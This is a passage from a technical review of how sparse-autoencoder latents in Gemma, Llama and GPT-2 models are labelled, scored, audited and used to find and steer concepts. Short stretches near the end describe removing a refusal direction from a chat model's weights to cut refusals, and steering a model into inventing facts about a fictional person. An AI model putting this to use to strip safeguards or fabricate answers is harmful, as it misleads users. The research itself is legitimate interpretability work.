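| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE, 262K | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

SAE latents are clearly easier to label than neurons, but a typical Gemma label scores only about halfway between random guessing and perfect prediction. A quarter of the labels for the 131K SAEs had a detection score of 0.63 or less. Scores were lowest in the first few layers and roughly level after that.

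Another reason for caution is that the test passages can reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The pipeline had cut the active passages so that the strongest activation nearly always fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked was right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that did the scoring. For 12 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a rule based only on the number of marked tokens was right 98% of the time, compared with 79% for the language models. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code.

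This doesn't prove that the scorers used the shortcut. Random labels scored 0.51 in Paulo and colleagues' results, whereas a scorer that relied on the marks alone would have done well with any label. Chen also compared simulation scores on the stored passages with scores on passages cut at random places. Scores were higher on the stored passages, but the test did not show that the cutting changed which latents scored highest.

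Chen found that in the current version of Paulo and colleagues' library, 10 of the 50 active test passages for each latent had already been shown to the explainer, which could inflate the scores. Keeping the explanation and test passages separate would avoid this problem, and scoring some shuffled labels would provide a baseline.

### What it costs to label 30 million latents

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs \$200 per million latents. The table extends their figures to the roughly 30 million latents in Gemma Scope, with 100 test passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and main scorer.

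| Step | Per 100,000 latents | For 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Writing labels | \$20 | \$6,000 |
| Embedding scores | \$50 | \$15,000 |
| Detection scores | \$588 | \$176,000 |
| Fuzzing scores | \$676 | \$203,000 |
| Simulation scores, all tokens at once | \$3,600 | \$1.1 million |
| Simulation scores, token by token | \$18,700 | \$5.6 million |

The cost estimate for writing labels looks low. The fuzzing estimate implies a price of about 34 cents per million input tokens. At that price, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent would cost about \$440 per million latents, before counting the instructions. Scoring would still cost far more.

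A more expensive model changes the total a great deal. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used the same method with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They paid about \$50 for 540 latents, of which \$5 was for writing labels and \$45 for detection and fuzzing scores. At that rate, the cost in dollars for 30 million latents would be

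$$30{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{50}{540} \approx 2{,}800{,}000$$

with about \$280,000 for writing and \$2.5 million for scoring.

These estimates use prices from 2024 and 2025, and token prices change quickly, so a token count is more useful for planning. Detection and fuzzing together take about 36,600 input tokens per latent, or 1.1 trillion for 30 million latents. Each additional 10 cents per million input tokens adds about \$110,000 to the total cost. About 70% of the input tokens are repeated from one request to the next, and some providers charge less for repeated text.

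Few projects need to score every latent. By the same estimates, labelling the 1.7 million latents from one residual-stream SAE per layer of Gemma 2 2B would cost about \$340, and scoring them with both methods would cost about \$21,500. Scoring 1,000 latents from each of the 408 SAEs in Gemma Scope's regular grid would cost about \$5,200. That sample is large enough to compare dictionaries, but it wouldn't show which of the unscored latents have bad labels.

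### How many latents have labels

There seems to be no published count of the labelled latents on Neuronpedia, but several studies show that coverage is uneven. Paulo and colleagues released labels for three sets of Gemma 2 9B SAEs: the residual stream at both widths, and the MLP output at 16K. If every latent in those sets had a label, that would make

$$42 \times (16{,}384 + 131{,}072 + 16{,}384) = 6{,}881{,}280$$

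or about 37% of the latents in Gemma Scope's grid for that model. The release does not include the attention outputs or the wider MLP dictionaries.

Labels cover much less of Gemma Scope 2. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that Neuronpedia provided labels at only 4 of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers, the four for which Gemma Scope 2 has its fuller range of dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for the other layers too, but they could not be searched by label.

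Scores are even rarer. Among the first 1,200 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Chen found only 12 with stored fuzzing tests. Most labels on the site therefore come with no indication of how reliable they are.

If no Neuronpedia label contains the word for a concept, that is weak evidence that no latent responds to it. A better way to search is to run examples of the concept through the model, record which latents are active, and label only those. At the rate Andrylie and colleagues paid, writing and scoring labels for 100 latents would cost about \$9.

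### Labels with a grammar

Ordinary labels are hard to compare because two descriptions of the same pattern can use different words. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a small formal language, modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches that exact string.
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
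- `[:field color:]` matches anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue".

A label can combine these elements. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a politician's last name after a title. A label can also require a context, such as politics, which would distinguish "Green Party" from "green apple".

Boggust and colleagues tested the language on GPT-2 small and on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using 100 latents per layer. The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, though the statistical test confirmed this for only some measures. They were much shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for labels from Paulo and colleagues' method. They were also more consistent. Given different excerpts for the same GPT-2 latent, the explainer produced an identical structured label 34% of the time, but never the same label twice with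 Paulo and colleagues' method.

This consistency helps in a list of a whole model's latents, where many entries are repeats. Two latents in different layers of Gemma 2 2B both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their ordinary labels differed, but both structured labels were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, so a text search would match them. The structured labels also help compare layers. In all the models, later layers needed longer labels with more categories and fewer exact words.

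People can use the labels without much training. In a study, 24 AI experts read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the latent and one that should narrowly fail to. They did at least as well with structured labels on 9 of 12 latents. Short labels can mislead, however. The label `[:field musician:]` belongs to a latent that is active on the names of famous musicians, but a reader might expect it to respond to "guitarist" too. The grammar also doesn't help with a latent that responds to many unrelated things, for which the explainer produces a long list of alternatives.

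### Reading the direction itself

The methods above all need examples of the latent in use. A verbalizer instead takes a latent's decoder direction and writes a label from that alone. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, built one by training Gemma 3 models to describe directions from Gemma Scope 2. They give the model a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and add the direction to the residual stream at the last few tokens of the prompt:

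$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the normal residual-stream vector, $\hat{v}$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the vectors at those tokens. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth of that average length. Training adjusts only the later layers and teaches the model to complete the prompt with the latent's Neuronpedia label. Because many of those labels are unreliable, Meng and colleagues first filtered them with another language model.

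The verbalizer trained on 48,000 labels at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B produced labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of 1,000 new latents that had passed the strictest filter. Without training, the same model's labels agreed for about 1%. After training, agreement was 81% for low-numbered latents, which Matryoshka training tends to make more general. Agreement was much lower in later layers and smaller models. With 12,000 training labels, it fell from 49% at layer 16 to 20% at layer 53, and in the 1B model it never exceeded 17% on the same kind of test.

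A verbalizer can also label dictionaries that it was not trained on. The layer 16 verbalizer reached 66% on a narrower SAE at the same layer with no further training. To apply it to a smaller Gemma model, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map between the two models' activations, which needs no labels. This worked slightly better than training a verbalizer on the smaller model itself for the 1B model (17% against 15%), but worse for the 4B model (32% against 39%).

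These percentages measure agreement with another automatic label, and the judge was lenient, counting two labels as agreeing if one was a special case of the other or if they were closely associated. The tests also left out latents with no clear pattern, so the results are weak evidence of how the verbalizer would do on a whole dictionary. In some disagreements, the verbalizer's label was better. For a latent that is active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer's is "forever".

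In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe directions from the Llama Scope SAEs for its own residual stream, then tested it on 1,550 new latents. A judge rated how similar its labels were to Neuronpedia's on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 76, compared with 59 for copying the label of the most similar latent in the training set, so the model had learned to do more than look up near matches. Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size, scored 70, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing its own directions.

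Li and colleagues also used a simulation score, which compares a label with real activations instead of with another label. The new labels scored 45, about the same as the 43 for the Neuronpedia labels the model had learned from. This is better evidence than agreement alone, but it isn't fully independent because the simulator had also been trained on Neuronpedia labels.

Once trained, a verbalizer needs only a short prompt for each latent rather than a large collection of text, so it could fill in many of the missing labels with little compute. For now, it is most promising for residual-stream SAEs. When Li and colleagues tried directions from other parts of the model, their explainers reproduced the labels poorly. Dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs still need the slower method based on examples.

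## Checking whether the labels are right

Most labels on Neuronpedia have no score, and a score is only one language model's rating of a description written by another. Someone has to read a random sample of the labels in a dictionary, alongside the texts that activate each latent, to estimate how many are right. Meng and colleagues did this before training their verbalizer and found that most of the entries they checked were unusable.

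### Auditing a random sample

Meng and colleagues drew 200 latents at random from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. This SAE reads the residual stream at layer 31 and has 262,144 latents and a medium L0. For each latent, they looked for a clear pattern in the texts that activate it most strongly. They found none for 155 latents. They then compared the other 45 with their Neuronpedia labels and judged 23 labels accurate and 22 inaccurate. So 23 of the 200 latents, or 11.5%, had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

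The two questions are worth keeping separate because their remedies differ. A better explainer could fix the 22 wrong labels, which would raise the share of usable entries to 22.5%. It could do little for the other 155 unless some of them turn out to have a recognisable effect on the model's output.

A sample of 200 also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If a share $\hat p$ of a random sample of $n$ latents passes, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for the whole dictionary is

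$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat p = 0.115$ and $n = 200$, this gives 7.8% to 16.7%, or between about 20,000 and 44,000 good entries in the dictionary. Among latents with a clear pattern, 23 of 45 labels were accurate (51%), with a wider interval of 37% to 65%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many latents.

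The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It does not cover disagreement about what counts as a clear pattern, and Meng and colleagues give no detailed rubric for their manual check. They do publish the instructions for the language model that later filtered their training labels, which would make a good rubric for people too. That model saw up to 12 excerpts per latent, with the most active token marked, and made three judgments:

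- Consistency, from 1 to 5: do the marked tokens have the same meaning or function? A shared topic is not enough.
- Specificity, from 1 to 5: is the label a precise account of the pattern? "Important words" would score low.
- Matches: for each excerpt, does the label cover the marked token?

A label qualified for training if it scored at least 4 on both scales and matched at least seven of eight excerpts. The instructions also warn against attributing an activation to text after the marked token, which cannot have caused it because the model processes text from left to right. For example, a latent that is active on a digit just before two closing brackets is not a "closing bracket" latent.

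### Why one dictionary does not settle the matter

The number of labels that passed this filter varied a lot between layers. Meng and colleagues set aside 2,200 passing labels for testing and trained on 48,000 if they had enough, or else on 24,000 or 12,000. At layer 16 of the 27B model they had enough for 48,000, so at least 19% of that dictionary passed. At layer 31 they didn't have enough for 24,000, so fewer than 10% passed, assuming that the filter covered every labelled latent. Layers 40 and 53 were in between. The layer about halfway up also had the fewest passing labels in the 1B and 4B models. The audited layer was therefore probably one of the worst, and 11.5% is likely too low for Gemma Scope 2 as a whole.

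Qualified labels were also more common among low-numbered latents, which tend to be active more often. A random sample of latents counts rare and common latents equally. That is right for judging the dictionary as a list, but someone reading the labels of the active latents on a prompt needs to know how often those labels are right. An auditor could estimate this by picking tokens at random and then one active latent on each. The result would probably be higher than 11.5%, although some very frequent latents are hard to interpret.

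### A tenth bad or a tenth good

Llama Scope reports that about 10% of sampled latents were uninterpretable, which sounds like nearly the opposite result. The researchers sampled 128 latents from each of six narrow residual-stream SAEs, one TopK and one ordinary ReLU at each of layers 7, 15 and 23. GPT-4o read the 20 contexts that activated each latent most strongly, described the latent, and rated how clear the pattern was from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked some by hand, and about 10% deserved a 1, for "no discernible pattern".

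Both results can be true because the standards were so different. On He and colleagues' scale, a latent scores 2 if its contexts share a broad theme without much structure, and 3 if quite a few of them don't fit the pattern. They counted scores of 2 or higher as interpretable because they found finer distinctions hard to draw. Meng and colleagues would presumably have rejected many of these latents. He and colleagues also didn't check whether the labels were right, so a latent with a loose theme of sport and a label about cooking would pass their test but fail the audit.

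The dictionaries also differ. Llama Scope's had 32,768 latents and came from a base model, while the audited one had eight times as many and came from a chat model. Only an audit of both with the same rubric would show how much of the gap is real. Both teams looked at the strongest activations, so neither result shows how often a latent with a clear pattern is also weakly active on unrelated text.

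### Changing the language, script or wording

A label can fit the texts it came from and still fail on others. Karne tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence from one to the other changes only the letters.

The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases checked by native speakers. The dictionaries were narrow, very sparse Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 27B. Karne selected latents that had labels describing content and were active on the last token of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the latents were inactive on those versions.

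| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. They missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin script (interval 1.23 to 1.48). A layer 40 latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. When Karne checked a sample of the latents that had missed, their labels were mostly accurate for the texts that activated them most, so an audit based on those texts would have passed them.

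The gap between English and Serbian is probably an overestimate, because Karne chose the latents for being active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem. Karne also checked just the last token, so a latent that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss.

The labeller does not seem to cause the misses. Miss rates were about the same when a different language model wrote the labels, and when Karne dropped the requirement that labels describe content. The latents themselves respond to a narrower range of text than their labels suggest. Some latents do respond across languages. On average, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the latents active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Someone who uses a latent to monitor for a topic should still measure its miss rate in each language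 they expect to see.

### How a poor label can get a good score

The shortcuts that Chen found in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests have a counterpart in the current version of Paulo and colleagues' library. There, every inactive passage has a mark on its 25th token, but only 4.3% of active passages do. A rule that answers "yes" whenever that token has no mark is right on 95.7% of active passages and all inactive ones, so without reading any label it scores

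$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.957 + 1) \approx 0.98$$

Chen proves that the highest possible score for a rule that uses only the marks is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$, where $D$ measures how much the marks differ between active and inactive passages, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). One remedy is to give each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active one, which makes $D$ zero. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

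Simulation scores have a similar weakness, because a predictor can get a competitive score using only information about which passages are active, not which words matter. In OpenAI's tests for GPT-2 XL neurons, the five passages that activate a neuron most come first. Predicting "active" throughout those five and "inactive" everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 did not receive the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut.

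There is little evidence so far that language models exploit the marks. In GPT-2 small's fuzzing tests, 11 active passages had no mark on the middle token, where a scorer using the shortcut would look for one. The three scorers Chen examined still accepted 9 or 10 of them. Eleven passages are too few to be sure, and the scorers might have used the number of marks instead.

Chen also compared the real labels with shuffled ones, using ordinary web text cut at random places. A commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so the real labels clearly carried information.

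Random inactive passages rarely reveal that a label is too broad, as with the label "the word stop". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two latents at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. One is active on "state", and the other is active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", seemingly everything that begins with "sta" except "state". Suppose the second latent's label is "words beginning with 'sta'". Few random passages contain "state", so the label would score close to 1. If the inactive passages all came from texts that activate the "state" latent, the label would score 0.5, because a scorer following it would answer "yes" every time.

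Neither Chen nor Kim and colleagues measured how far scores across a dictionary would fall if the inactive passages came from similar latents.

Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes it look more useful for searching than it is. Suppose a scorer using the label classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the latent is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would flag 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 inactive ones, so only one in twelve flagged passages would be active.

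### Labels as an answer key

When researchers use labels to train or test other methods, errors in the labels spread. Li and colleagues trained a model to describe Llama Scope latents, and an automatic judge scored how similar its descriptions were to Neuronpedia's labels. They examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score. In 43.5% of these cases, the mismatch arose because the Neuronpedia label was ambiguous or wrong. The trained model had made a clear mistake in about 27%. Another 18% involved latents that were active on fewer than one token in 100,000, too rarely to describe well, and in 11% the judge was wrong.

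For example, one latent is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model correctly described the latent as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

The 43.5% covers only cases where the two descriptions had nothing in common and misses those where both were wrong in the same way, so it is not an error rate for Llama Scope's labels. It does show that a new method can lose points for a correct description. Strict filtering helps. Meng and colleagues read 50 of the labels that had passed their filter and found them generally consistent with the texts. However, the filter removes most of the dictionary from the test.

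### Finding the source of a failure

A low score doesn't show whether the label or the latent is to blame. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool, to help people work this out. The user sorts latents into five categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | nothing | – |
| Missed syntax | the labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a prefix | label |
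| Missed context | the labels leave out a topic or tone | label |
| Noisy activation | the texts have no clear pattern | dictionary |
| Incoherent splitting | two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary point, as with "sta" and "state" | dictionary |

For each latent, the tool shows 20 texts from the whole range of activations, labels from three language models, the points where those labels agree, and three scores per label. The user judges some latents by hand, and a classifier extends these judgments to the rest.

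Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, the one that contains the "state" latent. In their results, 45% to 51% of the latents were classified as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. These figures are much less reliable than an audit, because each researcher categorized only about 100 latents by hand and the tool had not chosen them at random. To check the results, one of the tool's developers spent about eight hours, with help from a language model, deciding on the right categories for 233 latents. On a measure that gives all five categories equal weight, where 1 is perfect, the researchers' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

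Scores were a poor guide to which of the same 233 latents were noisy. Kim and colleagues tried a rule that sorted the latents by fixed thresholds, without human judgment. It recognised 10% of the noisy latents and passed 58% of them as well explained. With the tool, the researchers recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy latents.

One researcher read the points of agreement between labels before looking at the texts, and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who read the texts first did not have to reverse any. The three also differed in how strict they were about noise, so it makes sense for at least two people to judge part of any sample independently. At the developer's pace of about two minutes per latent, an audit of 200 latents would take one person a working day.

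### When to rely on a label

For browsing, an unchecked label is good enough as long as the reader also opens the activating texts. If a conclusion depends on one latent, a researcher should do more:

1. Read texts from the whole range of activations and write a description before looking at the label.
2. Check that the label covers the active tokens themselves, and not just the subject of the passages.
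3. Look up the latents with the most similar directions. If the label fits them equally well, make it narrower.
4. Write new sentences that fit the label and others that narrowly fail to, and run both through the model.
5. Repeat this in every language, script and style of text where the latent will be used, and record the miss rates.
6. If quoting a score, give the score for shuffled labels on the same passages, and make sure that the explainer never saw those passages.
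7. Before claiming that the latent affects the model's behaviour, change its activation and measure the result, since none of the other checks test this.

A claim about many labels, such as how many latents in a model concern deception, needs an audit of the same dictionaries. If the claim rests on labels that contain a certain word, the random sample should come from those labels. The audit should report how many latents had a clear pattern and how many of those had an accurate label, with an interval for each.

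## Finding a concept and testing that it matters

Because so many latents have a poor label or none, a search for a concept should start from examples. It usually has five steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the active latents at every layer.
3. Rank the latents by how well they separate the two sets.
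4. Read the texts that activate the best few, and test those latents on prompts that played no part in the ranking.
5. Ablate or amplify the latents that pass, and compare the effect with that of the same change to random latents.

Fresh prompts are necessary because the list of latents is so long. With ten prompts in each set, a latent that is active on a random half of all prompts has about a one-in-a-million chance of being active on all ten in the first set and none in the second. If all 1.7 million latents in a list for Gemma 2 2B behaved like this, one or two would separate the sets perfectly by chance. Using twenty prompts per set would almost remove this problem, but adding prompts doesn't help if the sets differ in some other way. When Smith and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, they found from the latents that the two collections also differed in formatting,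 such as whether prompts ended in brackets.

For the last step, suppose that a latent has activation $z$ and decoder direction $d$ at a token where the residual stream is $x$. Changing the activation to $a$ while keeping the reconstruction error gives

$$x' = x + (a - z)\,d$$

Ablation sets $a$ to zero, while steering sets it to a high value or adds a fixed multiple of $d$. A more thorough form of removal, weight orthogonalisation, edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has no component along $d$. No part of the model can then write in that direction, even where the latent was inactive.

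Amplifying a latent tests whether it can cause a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it, so the results can differ. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Fifteen latents responded very selectively to particular names. Ablating one weakened the model's preference for the right name, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts with all fifteen ablated. The most selective latents also tended to have less effect. This is one small experiment, but it shows why a high rank in step 3 isn't enough to establish that a latent matters.

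### Names the model knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to test whether Gemma 2 distinguishes names it can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the 2B and 9B models complete facts about each. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

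They then ran every layer's residual-stream SAE on the last token of each name, and scored each latent by the difference between how often it was active on the two groups:

$$s = f_{known} - f_{unknown}$$

A latent active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction finds latents for unknown names. The researchers scored each latent on four types of name and chose the one whose lowest score was highest, to avoid a latent that works only for basketball players, for example. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

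Scores rose until about layer 9 of the 2B model and then levelled off. The best latent for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the best latent for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ends, the "unknown" latents were active more often and the "known" ones less often, as expected. The latents may simply track how familiar a string of tokens is, which would also explain these results.

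The team then changed the latents in the chat models, which have learned to decline some questions they can't answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the "unknown" latent made the 2B model refuse almost every time. Steering with the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

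The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vectors, and a change that large could disturb a model in many ways. The team therefore also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The orthogonalisation test is stronger evidence, because it adds nothing to the model. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, so the chat model seems to rely on that direction when it declines to answer. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. In the 2B model, steering towards "unknown" also lowered the weight that later attention heads gave to the name, which may be how it blocks recall.

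In a second search, the team looked for latents that predict wrong answers. They left out refusals and compared activations just before right and wrong answers. The best latent in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model had an AUC of 0.73. AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ordinary text, this latent is active on phrases such as "reasons unknown" and "not disclosed". It gives some information about whether an answer will be wrong, but would miss many errors.

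### Languages in Llama 3.2 1B

Andrylie and colleagues searched for latents specific to one language. They used EleutherAI's SAEs for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, which have about two million latents across 16 layers. Their text consisted of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages.

With 15 groups instead of two, a simple difference no longer works as a score. They measured how often a latent is active in each language, divided by the total to get shares $p_k$, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

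$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Low entropy means a latent's activity is concentrated in few languages. A latent active on 40% of Thai tokens and 2% of tokens in each of two other languages would have an entropy of 0.37, compared with 1.10 for one equally active in all three.

A latent also had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 latents qualified, most of them in the middle and late layers. Latents shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits the theory that a model converts its input into a form common to many languages and later converts the result back.

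To test the latents, the researchers changed all of those for a given language together, in every layer. Suppressing them raised perplexity mainly in that language. Suppressing neurons chosen in a similar way had a smaller effect that was less specific to that language. English was an exception, possibly because its latents are more specialised.

Amplifying the latents could change the language of the output. The model wrote 100 texts without a prompt for each setting. Stronger steering produced more texts in the target language but also more incoherent ones. Some outputs were programs with German or Spanish text inside otherwise normal code, so the steering had not overwritten everything.

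The latents could also identify the language of a text, by counting activations of each language's latents and picking the language with the highest total. This method did slightly worse than fastText, a small and widely used text classifier, but it shows which words led to the decision. Some latents are less specific than the selection rules suggest. For example, one "Japanese" latent is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words.

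### Emotion, senses and social life in Gemma 3

People asked what "justice" brings to mind often mention feelings and situations, whereas language models mostly list related words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 models with human answers and found no correlation above 0.37, although answers from two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. The best models came much closer (0.76, against about 0.89 for people) when asked to rate words directly on scales such as emotion or colour. The models seemed to have the information but not to use it in the same way, so the team used Gemma Scope 2 to look for it inside the 4B and 12B chat models of Gemma 3.

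The researchers started with 426 nouns that people had rated as sensory, emotional, social or abstract. For each noun, another model wrote ten sentences ending in that word. The researchers deleted the word and recorded which latents were active at the point where Gemma was about to produce it. A latent became a candidate for a category if it was typically active for at least five of the category's nouns. They then compared the candidates' activations with human ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales.

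On most scales, the best latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. Picking the best of many candidates exaggerates a correlation, but probably not by much here. With 751 words, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{750}} \approx 0.037,$$

so even the largest of several million would rarely be much above 0.2. A latent could still follow something that merely goes along with the scale. A latent for concrete objects, for example, would correlate with ratings for colour.

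Steering is meant to settle this, but the evidence is mixed. With the best social latent held at a high value, Gemma 3 4B produced 14.7% more social properties, and the best latent for inner states gave a 9.4% increase in its category. The other three increases were between 1.7% and 5.3%. The main experiment did not include random latents for comparison, so it's hard to know whether increases of a few percent are specific to the chosen latent. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the steering as a sanity check, and they found that the latents were also active on words outside their categories.

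### When a search finds nothing

If a search like these had found no latent for emotion, the model might still represent it. The search might have covered the wrong layer or token, or the dictionary might have split the concept among many specific latents, none of which separates the prompts well. The dictionary could also have lost the information altogether.

An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how to tell some of these apart. They tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from its layer 20 activations, comparing SAE latents with a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each entry of the activation vector from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in its training data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. Classifiers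 using about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new data.

So a search for one "harmful request" latent would have failed, although the information was there. To find out whether the SAE had spread this information over many latents or lost it, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. If the information had only been spread out, this probe should have done as well as the original probe. It did significantly worse on the new data, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of the gap between the latents and the probe.

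When a search fails, it therefore helps to train a linear probe on the raw activations. If the probe succeeds, the dictionary search missed information about the concept. The model may still not have a single feature for it, since a probe can combine many weak signals. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a "harmful intent" feature or the model had none.

### Do simpler tools work better?

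A researcher who already has labelled examples can train a linear probe in seconds without a dictionary, so even a successful search may have been unnecessary. Three groups have compared the two approaches, and all found that SAEs did worse than probes.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers of the Gemma 2 chat models, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote training and test passages for every concept, including some deliberately difficult test passages, such as ones that used a related word in a different sense. *AxBench* tested how well each method detected the concept and, separately, how well it steered the model towards the concept while the model followed an ordinary instruction.

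A judge gave each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any scale gets 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
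| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as a direction.

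Poor latent labels explain most of the SAEs' failure at concept detection. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead of the latents' own labels, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine tenths of the gap to difference in means. But counting words did almost as well, so the test may not have required much understanding of the concepts.

Better detection did not lead to better steering, for either SAEs or probes. A probe learns the direction that best separates the examples, which includes corrections for irrelevant differences between them. Steering along that direction therefore may not add the concept. For the same reason, researchers usually detect a concept with a latent's encoder direction and steer with its decoder direction.

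Most comparisons give probes plenty of clean examples, which leaves SAEs little room to help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested harder conditions, using 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B and repeating the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns from limited data.

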